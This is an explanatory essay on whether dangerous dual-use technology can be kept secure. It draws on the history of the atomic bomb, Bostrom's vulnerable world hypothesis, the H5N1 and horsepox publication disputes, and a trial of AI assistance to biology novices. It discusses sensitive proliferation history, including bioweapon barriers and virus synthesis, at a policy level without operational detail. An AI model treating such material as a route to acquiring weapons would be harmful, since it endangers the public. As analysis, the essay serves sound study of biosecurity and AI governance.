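# Can Dangerous Dual-Use Technology Be Kept Secure, and What Follows for Collaborative Research?

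## What has to be kept secure?

Dual-use technology is knowledge or equipment that people can use for both peaceful and harmful purposes. An enrichment plant can supply fuel for power stations or uranium for bombs. A laboratory that studies a virus to make a vaccine may learn things that would help someone spread the disease. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) describe AI as dual-use in the same way that human intelligence is, since some tasks that need intelligence are benign and others are not. For instance, software that searches other software for weaknesses is equally useful for repairing them and for breaking in.

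Governments, companies and laboratories try to keep the harmful uses of dual-use technology out of the wrong hands. Whether they can depends a good deal on what they are guarding. The fission bomb is a useful illustration because five major powers worked on one during the Second World War and historians have studied their attempts closely.

A fission bomb draws its energy from splitting atomic nuclei. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei, and in the right material this chain reaction grows explosively. That material is called fissile material, which here means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials calls these the key ingredients of nuclear weapons in *About IPFM*. Every nuclear weapon needs at least one of them, and both are hard to make. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235,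 the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains in *Fissile Materials Basics* that enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, is difficult and expensive. Plutonium comes from nuclear reactors.

Anyone who wants to build a nuclear bomb needs five things: the idea that a bomb is possible, a design, people with the skill to build it, the fissile material, and the equipment that makes the material. A government can try to guard any of them.

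### What the first builders found hard

Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) lists the prerequisites for the first bomb. A programme needed the basic concepts (fission and the chain reaction), a major political commitment, and the development of the bomb itself. It could build either a uranium or a plutonium bomb, and there was more than one way to obtain the material for each. Ord graded every prerequisite on four levels of difficulty. Almost every major power could achieve the easy ones in under a year. Some powers failed or lost years at the second level, and the third took the best people in the world about a year of concerted effort. The top level, "extreme", required many years of worldwide scientific enquiry or the largest industrial project anyone had ever undertaken. Ord assigned the grades by his own judgement, based on how long each step took and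 how many programmes failed at it.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw the military use. In the next few years only one other person, Lev Landau in the Soviet Union, had the same idea. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, and they found the explanation, obvious in hindsight, only in December 1938. After news of fission got out in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised, within about a week of one another, that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway.

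Nobody yet knew whether an atomic bomb was practical. Ord likens a government's position to an auction in which every bidder pays and most get nothing, because it might spend a fortune and still have no weapon. Cost estimates were also poor. In 1941 a British committee put the cost of a plant for uranium bombs at $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times that. The mere fact that a bomb could work was therefore among the most valuable secrets of the war, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it to everyone. The Soviet Union scaled up its programme immediately afterwards.

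The difficulty of designing a bomb depended on the material. A uranium bomb was comparatively easy to design. A plutonium bomb required implosion, a much harder method, which Ord thinks the Americans would probably not have had in time without three particular experts. But design was a small part of the expense. Los Alamos, the laboratory where the designers worked, accounted for 4 per cent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme.

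The Manhattan Project, which employed a little over 125,000 people in June 1944, spent most of its money on producing fissile material. Oak Ridge, the site of the uranium plants, took about 60 per cent of the project's cost, and the plutonium plant at Hanford took another 20 per cent. Nuclear Monitor (2008), reporting on a study by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, also calls producing fissile material the most difficult step in making a nuclear weapon. Controlling uranium ore is a poor substitute for controlling fissile material. The United States and Britain held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but low-grade ore is too abundant for anyone to hold it all.

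Equipment should be listed separately because most of the money spent on material went into building plants. Construction made up 89 per cent of the cost of gaseous diffusion, the main process in the uranium effort, up to December 1945, though the share would have fallen as the plant continued to run. Anyone who acquires a working plant therefore avoids much of the original cost. The cost can also fall as engineering improves. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got the gas centrifuge to work, with improvements that Ord considers relatively minor. The wartime programmes had abandoned this separation method, but it proved about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. The protection that scarce material gives therefore depends on the engineering of the day as well as on nature.

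Ord's table does not list skill separately, but a programme with a design and a stock of material still needs people who can turn them into a weapon. Much of what these people know is tacit knowledge, skill that they learn by doing and from one another and that documents do not fully convey. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the concept, said that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes this knowledge as residing in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams.

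Michael Aaron Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that missing skill will probably slow a weapons programme and make it more expensive without stopping it, and the cases support no stronger conclusion. He points to the second American weapons laboratory, which the government decided to set up at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. They had also chosen novel designs and materials, so inexperience does not fully explain the failures. The Soviet Union had plans from its spies and still needed four years to build a bomb, but it had to build an entire nuclear industry in that time, so the delay does not isolate the effect of skill either. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes a smaller case in which that effect is clearer. Iranian engineers had the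 materials and plenty of information for making centrifuges, but they lost a significant number of machines before they traced the problem to a lapse of cleanliness during assembly, which probably delayed them by weeks.

### What copies and what does not

An idea or a file can be copied without loss at almost no cost. The original stays where it was, so the owner may never notice, and no one can take the copy back. Fissile material, by contrast, is a physical substance, so stealing some leaves a gap in the inventory. Only one party can hold a given kilogram, and the police may recover it.

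Copying information also does little to spread it if nobody reads the copy. In 1940, Soviet physicists published a correct measurement of graphite, a material for reactors, in a leading American journal. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and appear never to have noticed the paper. Ord counts their error among the important obstacles to the German programme.

Weapons-design skill spreads only as fast as people can be trained. Dennis reports that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 designers of that standard. Because design depends on such people, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". People who have the skill also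 take it with them when they move. In Carrigan's account, states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons almost always relied on their own scientists, many of whom had trained in foreign laboratories, often under a civilian energy programme. These states almost never recruited foreigners, though Dennis mentions an apparent exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who seems to have taught Iranians one specialised technology.

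A biological agent and an AI model fit on the same list, but the difficulties fall in other places.

| What to guard | Fission bomb | Biological agent | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A bomb is feasible | A dangerous change to an organism is feasible | A given ability is within reach |
| Design | Drawings and calculations | Genetic sequence, written methods | Algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that make training cheaper or more effective) |
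| Skill | Experience of building weapons | Laboratory experience | Experience of training large models |
| Material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | The organism itself | Model weights |
| Equipment | Enrichment plants, reactors | Laboratory equipment, much of it in ordinary use | Large numbers of specialised chips |

A living agent reproduces, so a small sample can become a large one, and an inventory gives far less assurance than it does with plutonium. The equipment for working with living agents is also much more widespread than nuclear equipment, since hospitals and universities need it. Security therefore depends more on the skill required, but equipment can replace skill. PCR, a standard technique for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with what Dennis calls "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

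Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. They are AI's counterpart to the bomb's fissile material, since producing them takes a long run on very expensive equipment, but they are an unusual material because they are a file and can be copied as easily as a drawing. A thief who takes them skips the training but still needs hardware, because computing power is crucial for deploying AI as well as for developing it (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Brundage and colleagues had already contrasted hardware, which an attacker may find costly to obtain, with software and research findings, which spread easily. At that time, other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. But the field then published most of its work, often with the source code, and a developer that keeps its methods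 secret can expect them to spread more slowly.

### Three kinds of protection

Secrecy is the natural protection for ideas and designs. Governments rely mainly on classification, which means marking information as secret at a level that reflects the harm its release would do, with legal penalties for disclosure. The United States has a special category for nuclear weapons information, Restricted Data, which applies from the moment the information exists, whoever creates it. Compartmentalisation, or need-to-know, means giving people only the information their task requires, so that one leak does not expose everything. These measures do not protect against independent discovery, as Szilard found in 1939.

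Control of access covers people and things. A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. It is a defence against insiders, people with authorised access who leak, steal or sabotage. For material and equipment, control means fences, guards, locks and export licences, and keeping the material at fewer sites. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports that the world held roughly 1,250 tons of highly enriched uranium and 550 tons of separated plutonium in May 2022, in more than 20 countries. It ranks moving such stocks to fewer sites among the most effective ways to reduce the risk of theft. Those stocks matter to the argument from difficulty because someone who steals the material does not need to repeat the industrial effort of the Manhattan Project to produce it.

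Detection followed by a response assumes that the other two will sometimes fail. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, includes all of this in its definition of nuclear security: preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and other malicious acts. Detection protects nothing unless someone responds, and responding takes time. Slow-to-learn skills and bulky equipment help the defender, because a programme that must build plants and train people gives others months or years to notice and act, whereas a copied file gives them no such delay. Dennis argues that the time a state spends acquiring tacit knowledge gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work.

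The people running a secret project also have to worry about detection of existence, where outsiders learn that the project is under way, and loss of content, where outsiders obtain what its members know or have made. The Soviet Union both detected the American bomb project and obtained its designs. According to Ord, Soviet scientists inferred that the project existed when the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals. Secrecy itself gave the project away, and Ord sees no obvious way the Americans could have avoided this. The designs came from spies, and by 1944 the head of the Soviet programme was reviewing some 3,000 pages of their documents in a single batch. Either kind of failure can happen without the other, since a laboratory too large to hide may still protect its results, and a small one may lose everything to a single insider before the public has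 heard of it.

Three claims bear on how far such protection can succeed. First, if anyone could make a superweapon from ordinary materials, a catastrophe would already have happened. Second, large joint projects raise both the stakes and the chance of detection. Third, nuclear secrecy and staff vetting in the defence industry show what protection can achieve.

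## Would a superweapon made from ordinary materials already have brought catastrophe?

Fission bombs are rare largely because fissile material is so hard to make. Other weapons might not need anything so scarce. Nobody has yet used a superweapon made from ordinary materials, but that doesn't necessarily mean that people couldn't build one.

*Three Worlds Decide*, an instalment of Eliezer Yudkowsky's science-fiction story *Three Worlds Collide*, makes this argument briefly. A starship officer asks his commander, Akon, whether history would have looked quite different if the ancient Greeks could have made the equivalent of nuclear weapons "from materials just lying around". Akon replies, "It would have been shorter." In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom develops the same idea in far more detail in a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes".

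### Easy nukes

In Bostrom's alternative history, Leo Szilard discovers that a nuclear bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way. He wants to keep this secret, but few other physicists will stop publishing unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret. Meanwhile physics advances, and before long any inventive science student can work out the method.

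Suppose Szilard convinces the US government of the danger. It could ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, but it could not explain the ban without revealing the secret. Universities would have to close their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists would wonder what the government was hiding. Some would guess, and some of those would tell their friends. An opponent of the ban might publish the method on purpose. Even if nobody in the United States talked, scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

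The government could instead try to remove the ingredients. No civilisation can do without metal. A government could ban glass and seize batteries, but broken glass would remain for years and people would hide batteries before the police came. Bostrom thinks the public would accept such measures only after several cities had been destroyed. Enforcing them would take paid informers, constant police raids and perhaps execution on the spot. People would abandon the cities and live without electricity. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor to build more, though the survivors' descendants still remember how to build them.

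Threats of punishment do not stop people who are willing to die. Reducing the number of such people would not help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from easily made weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon will be. Ruining civilisation might take hundreds of willing users, or only one. Halving their number prevents disaster only if the original number was enough to ruin civilisation and half that number would not be.

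The remaining option is to catch people while they are preparing. Bostrom imagines a state in which everybody wears a camera and a microphone around the neck, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, such a system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. It would take years to build, and a tyrant could make very good use of it. Bostrom does not say whether the protection would be worth that risk. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), is extremely reluctant to accept such a regime and suspects there are other solutions, though he does not yet know which is the most promising. He also asks whether someone could design surveillance that prevents catastrophes with very strong guarantees of liberty.

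All of this happens in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly how the world is now. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. There is no reliable mechanism for solving global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

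The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of this condition. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Easy nukes illustrate the danger from individuals and small groups, but the hypothesis also covers other dangers, such as weapons that reward whichever state strikes first.

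### The argument in steps

Bostrom reasons from an easy weapon to a catastrophe. The reassuring argument runs the other way, from the lack of a catastrophe to the lack of an easy weapon:

1. Suppose that there is a method for making a weapon that destroys at least a city, and that the materials are cheap and available almost everywhere.
2. Suppose also that a large number of people know the method and could carry it out.
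3. In any large population, some people would use such a weapon whatever it cost them.
4. In the semi-anarchic default condition, no government could reliably stop them all.
5. Within a few years, therefore, such weapons would destroy cities, and people elsewhere would know about it.
6. No such weapon has destroyed a city.
7. Therefore either the method does not exist or only a few people know it.

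The argument depends mostly on the claim about motives. Bostrom lists ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and the wish to see what would happen, and notes that malicious hackers already act on many of these. He concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer. But al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, which comes close to a direct test of the claim, and Bostrom thinks both would probably have used them.

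A calculation shows how small the share of willing people can be. Suppose that 10 million people could build the weapon and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. Ten attempts a year are then expected. If people decide independently, the chance of a year with no attempt at all is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e^−10 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 0.005 per cent. One quiet year would therefore be strong evidence against the assumptions, and several decades of quiet would be overwhelming.

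The result depends heavily on how many people could build the weapon. The table varies only that number and keeps the one-in-a-million chance fixed.

| People able to build it | Expected attempts a year | Chance of no attempt in a year | Chance of no attempt in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.7% |
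| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 95% |

If a thousand specialists knew how to destroy a city with household goods, half a century could easily pass without any of them trying. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore good evidence that no such method is widely known, but almost no evidence against one confined to a small profession.

Good police work would delay the first disaster without changing the conclusion much. If the police stopped nine out of ten attempts in the original example, one attack a year would still be expected to succeed. The chance of a quiet year would rise to 37 per cent, but the chance of a quiet decade would be only about 0.005 per cent. Bostrom also expects that one attack would give other people the idea, so attacks would probably come in clusters. Quiet years would then be somewhat more common than the calculation implies, but bad years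 would be much worse.

The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the group that no threat can deter, but he does not base this on surveys or crime statistics, and he is counting people, whereas the calculation uses a yearly rate. Anyone who sees a 1 per cent chance that almost nobody would use such a weapon can be at most about 99 per cent sure of the argument's conclusion, however small the figures in the table. The record of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda is a good reason to keep that doubt small.

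### Would anyone be left to notice?

One objection is that the evidence comes only from survivors. If a weapon had killed everybody, nobody would be alive to notice, so people can't infer from humanity's survival so far whether such weapons are easy or hard to make. In Yudkowsky's story, Akon reasons similarly that because a species can easily blow up its own star, any species one meets in space must have managed not to do it.

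The objection is sound for a weapon that kills everyone the first time someone uses it. It is much weaker against the argument about easy nukes, because billions of people would survive the destruction of a city and know about it. Bostrom notes that one person would find it very hard to build hundreds of bombs and take them to hundreds of cities. In his scenario, civilisation would fall because hundreds of people acted separately, and the world would have seen the first few cities destroyed. The fact that no city has been lost this way is therefore real evidence that survivors can observe.

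Nielsen finds a related argument about ice-nine, a fictional form of water that freezes all the water it touches, reasonable only up to a point. The argument is that if ice-nine were easily possible, it would have formed somewhere by chance in the billions of years of Earth's history, and nobody would be alive today. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction of the arrangements have occurred by chance, and a person who understands water well could go straight to the dangerous ones. Although Nielsen does not think ice-nine is likely, he argues that people usually find new weapons by searching for them with improved knowledge, so the lack of a catastrophe before anyone had that knowledge is weak evidence that such weapons are impossible.

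### Would the discoverer keep quiet?

Yudkowsky raises a different objection in the story itself. After the exchange about the Greeks, the officer asks what different evidence people would see if a superweapon could be made from ordinary materials, and whether a physicist who noticed one would tell everybody. Akon realises that the physicist would hide the discovery and invent a cover story to keep others from looking there. Physicists in the story have done this by publishing a value for a physical constant that was ten billion times too small. According to the textbooks, nobody could check it without a machine the size of a small moon. With the true value, any ship with a medium-sized drive can make a star explode. The crew find out only because they compare the human figure with one in an alien archive. One reader of the instalment commented that the crew should now suspect other cover-ups.

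The argument's conclusion already allows that a few people may know, so this objection does not refute it. But the objection does show that the conclusion is not very reassuring. Bostrom calls scientists' known attempts to censor themselves half-hearted and ineffectual, but adds that a truly successful attempt would not necessarily appear in the public record.

How long such a silence could last depends mainly on how many people make the discovery. If each discoverer has a 10 per cent chance of talking, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 35 per cent for ten people and about 0.5 per cent for fifty. Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, for example, stayed almost entirely his own until news of fission led several physicists to it at once.

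A hint can also be enough to reveal a weapon design. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out the design, so withholding the details gave little protection. Anyone building the bomb would still need plutonium, and there is no known easy way to get it.

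A secret superweapon made from ordinary materials is therefore possible, but it would have to depend on knowledge that very few people have. One that any competent engineer could discover is much less plausible.

### Nuclear weapons from unenriched uranium

A weapon could be easier to make than a real nuclear bomb but harder to make than Bostrom's hypothetical one of glass and batteries. Suppose, contrary to fact, that people had learned around 1950 that natural uranium and ordinary construction explosives were enough for a nuclear bomb. Nobody would have needed an enrichment plant, and any small group could have managed the engineering. The remaining obstacle would have been getting the uranium.

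Governments would presumably seize the uranium mines, ban private possession of the metal and give up nuclear power. That would keep the bomb away from most individuals most of the time, since uranium, unlike glass, is not a household material. But uranium deposits exist on several continents, so any government determined to have a bomb could probably get one. Rebels or terrorists might occasionally obtain some uranium too.

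Such a world might survive a long time in a bad condition. In 1950 no country had intercontinental missiles and few had long-range bombers, so most of the new nuclear powers could have struck a distant enemy only by smuggling in a weapon. Fear might prevent many wars, but some of the remaining ones would be nuclear, and with so many possible culprits an attacker could hope to remain unidentified. The great powers would have a strong motive to police everyone else, perhaps by keeping their empires, and they might fight a nuclear war over who should do it.

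The lack of a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence about a weapon of this kind. Suppose that a hundred governments had it and that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it in a given year. They would use it once a decade on average, but the chance of a decade with no use would be 37 per cent, so a generation could grow up believing that the world was safe.

Bostrom considers an intermediate case in which five moderately skilled people need a year to build one bulky, fairly small bomb. He thinks most cities would probably escape and this might not count as a threat to civilisation, although well-funded terrorists would become much more dangerous. If the same team could instead make a disease capable of killing billions, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The threat depends on both how easy the weapon is to make and how much harm a single use does.

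### Has the danger from small groups been growing?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world has been moving towards easy nukes, as he argued in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), written in response to the paper before its journal publication. Many people in the technology industry were claiming that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, aircraft or hacking, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of these harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who asserted in 2012 that a person acting alone can kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar,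 and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

This fits the conclusion that nobody has so far made a superweapon available to millions of people. Sandberg's comparison is less reassuring about theft, since a thief does not pay the cost of building the weapon. The lack of a trend is also weak evidence against a sudden jump. For example, the trend in the power of explosives up to 1944 gave no reason to expect the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima the next year.

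Hanson's other complaint, about policy, is harder to answer. He fears that extreme and unlikely scenarios will distort decisions about government, much as lawyers warn that bad cases make bad law. For every unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent, someone can imagine another that it would cause. Hanson thinks Bostrom should have looked for new disadvantages of surveillance and global government as well as new advantages. Bostrom mentions despotism and the danger of a single point of failure, but he acknowledges that he gives the disadvantages little space. His argument is therefore a reason to take easy weapons seriously, but not a sufficient basis for deciding how much power to give governments in response.

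### Why the record cannot vouch for the next technology

If millions of people have known how to make a weapon for fifty years and nobody has attacked with it, that is strong evidence that the weapon is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But that record is no evidence about a weapon whose method is first published tomorrow.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Even if we assume that the future will resemble the past, this record is only moderately reassuring. Suppose people initially considered every possible share of black balls equally likely. After *n* draws without a black ball, the chance that the next *n* will also contain none is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half when *n* is large. People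 who started out more optimistic would calculate better odds, but partly because of that initial optimism.

The future may not resemble the past, either. Nielsen describes an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each covered by a thin protective layer. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones. Once they know enough chemistry, though, one of them could easily light a fire that spreads across the sand and consumes everything in its path. They could therefore be in mortal danger despite a history without fire. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but the point does not depend on the details.

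Expert judgement may be no better a guide than the historical record. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. He did have expertise, but in chemical explosives.

Nuclear weapons are hard to acquire because nobody has found a cheap way to get fissile material, not because the energy they release is expensive. Nielsen calculates that electricity equal to the energy of a thousand tons of TNT would cost roughly $50,000. A discovery could make fissile material cheaper to get, so Bostrom thinks it sensible to discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which might make enrichment cheaper or easier to hide.

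Bostrom imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a paper and a blogger then explaining how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might have only days or hours to respond, too little time to build a surveillance system or negotiate a treaty. Biology is the nearest real case to easy nukes, since its materials are much easier to get than plutonium.

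## Can dangerous findings be withheld in biology, where materials are easier to get?

Biology has no bottleneck comparable to fissile material. Smallpox comes closest, because the disease no longer occurs in nature and the only known stocks of variola, the virus that causes it, are held securely in Russia and the United States. But variola's genetic sequence has been public for decades, and companies make DNA to order. The virologists Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, concede that synthetic biology compromises the strategy of securing a pathogen by locking up samples. That leaves secrecy and the difficulty of the work as the main obstacles.

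### The bird flu papers

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wrote papers on versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The journals *Science* and *Nature* planned to publish the papers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had paid for both studies, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), a report by the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP.

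The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review the papers. In late 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the data that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* notes that the board had never recommended this before. Its members feared that terrorists might use the details. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that members also feared publication would prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

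The plan had several weaknesses. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and the press had reported them, so the board could at best keep the details secret. It had no power to make the journals or the authors comply. Health officials and some scientists had good reasons to see the full details, but there was no system for giving them only to those people. American and Dutch restrictions on exporting sensitive information were one obstacle to building such a system, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. In February 2012 a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

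The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, it also recommended publishing Fouchier's in full after further scientific review and revision. The researchers had clarified their results, explaining, for example, that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it, although early press reports had implied that they had. Most members now thought that the papers would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health workers spot dangerous strains in birds, and that international cooperation against pandemics depended on sharing information freely. On the first day of the meeting, the government had announced a policy for reviewing dual-use research that it funded.

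NIH accepted the advice in April, and the Dutch government granted Fouchier the export licence it had required. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, in a special issue that was free to read. The blog emptywheel (2012) immediately called the board's fears "entirely unfounded", though nobody could have known that on the day of publication. No known attack has drawn on the papers since, but this is only mildly reassuring, because few people could have used them.

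The moratorium concerned new experiments, though people often confuse it with the dispute about publication. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to a 60-day pause in work to make H5N1 more transmissible. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments and institutions review it. The pause lasted about a year, though the researchers could have ended it whenever they chose. It had no effect on the two papers, which both came out while it was in force, but it gave the US government time to write conditions for funding such work before most of it resumed. From 2014 to 2017, the government itself paused funding for some experiments with flu and two other viruses.

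Redaction failed largely because it came so late. By the time the board saw the papers, the experiments were finished, the viruses existed and many people knew roughly what the teams had done. A government that wants to avoid this has to decide whether the research is too risky before paying for it.

### A virus from mail-order DNA

Even that would not have stopped the next major dispute, because a private company paid for the work. In March 2017 the American firm Tonix Pharmaceuticals said it was developing a smallpox vaccine based on horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people. Nobody had found horsepox in the wild for decades. Scientists at the University of Alberta in Canada, with modest funding from Tonix, had re-created the virus from the genetic sequence of a sample taken in Mongolia in 1976 (Koblentz, 2018, *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*).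 The journal *PLOS ONE* published their paper in January 2018.

The decision to publish was up to the authors and the journal. *PLOS ONE*'s own committee for dual-use research reviewed the paper and allowed its publication. The American funding rules that followed the bird flu dispute did not apply to the project, which was Canadian and privately funded.

Nobody disputes that the work was dual-use. Noyce and Evans, who synthesized horsepox, acknowledge that any method for assembling it could also be used for variola, the virus that causes smallpox. They describe horsepox as the largest virus assembled so far and conclude that synthetic biology could probably be used to make any viral pathogen. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency*, objects that publishing the process made smallpox technically easier to make, and that the claimed benefits did not justify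 this. Koblentz examined those benefits and found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, give more weight to how hard it is to forecast the risks or benefits of a particular discovery.

Much of the disagreement is about how much the paper added to what people could already do. Other scientists had synthesised poliovirus in 2002, so the general approach was 15 years old. But horsepox is far larger, and synthesising it removed much of the doubt about whether smallpox could be made the same way. The company had announced this success ten months before the paper appeared, so withholding the paper would have kept only the details secret.

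Koblentz's objection seems more damaging to me because it does not depend on guessing what a terrorist would learn. If the benefit is small, even a small increase in the risk of smallpox is not worth accepting.

### Is skill the real barrier?

A published method is dangerous only if someone can carry it out. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, argues that this is much harder than most officials assume. She interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, studied the records of other programmes, and found that the programmes rarely achieved what their leaders expected, however much they spent. Living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them, so working with them depends heavily on tacit knowledge. That knowledge spreads when people work closely together for a long time and talk freely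 about what went wrong. A covert programme has to limit such contact to avoid discovery, which on her account makes it less effective.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. It had a lot of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax weapons, and in 1993 it released anthrax from a building it owned in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Later tests showed that the anthrax was a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve gas killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

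The case only partly supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Aum's members lacked skill, but they also had the wrong organism, so their failure doesn't show what they would have done with a dangerous one. The case is also more than thirty years old, and laboratories can now buy some of what used to require practice. And the need for skill doesn't protect against people who already have it. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a scientist in the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

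### What AI adds for a beginner

AI could weaken the barrier by giving a novice some of the help that an experienced colleague would. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

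The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a kind of virus used in gene therapy. Their only training was in safety and, before the groups were formed, the basics of using AI. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

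Only 4 of 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three tasks at the core of the process, compared with 5 of 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. It was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills best by watching someone.

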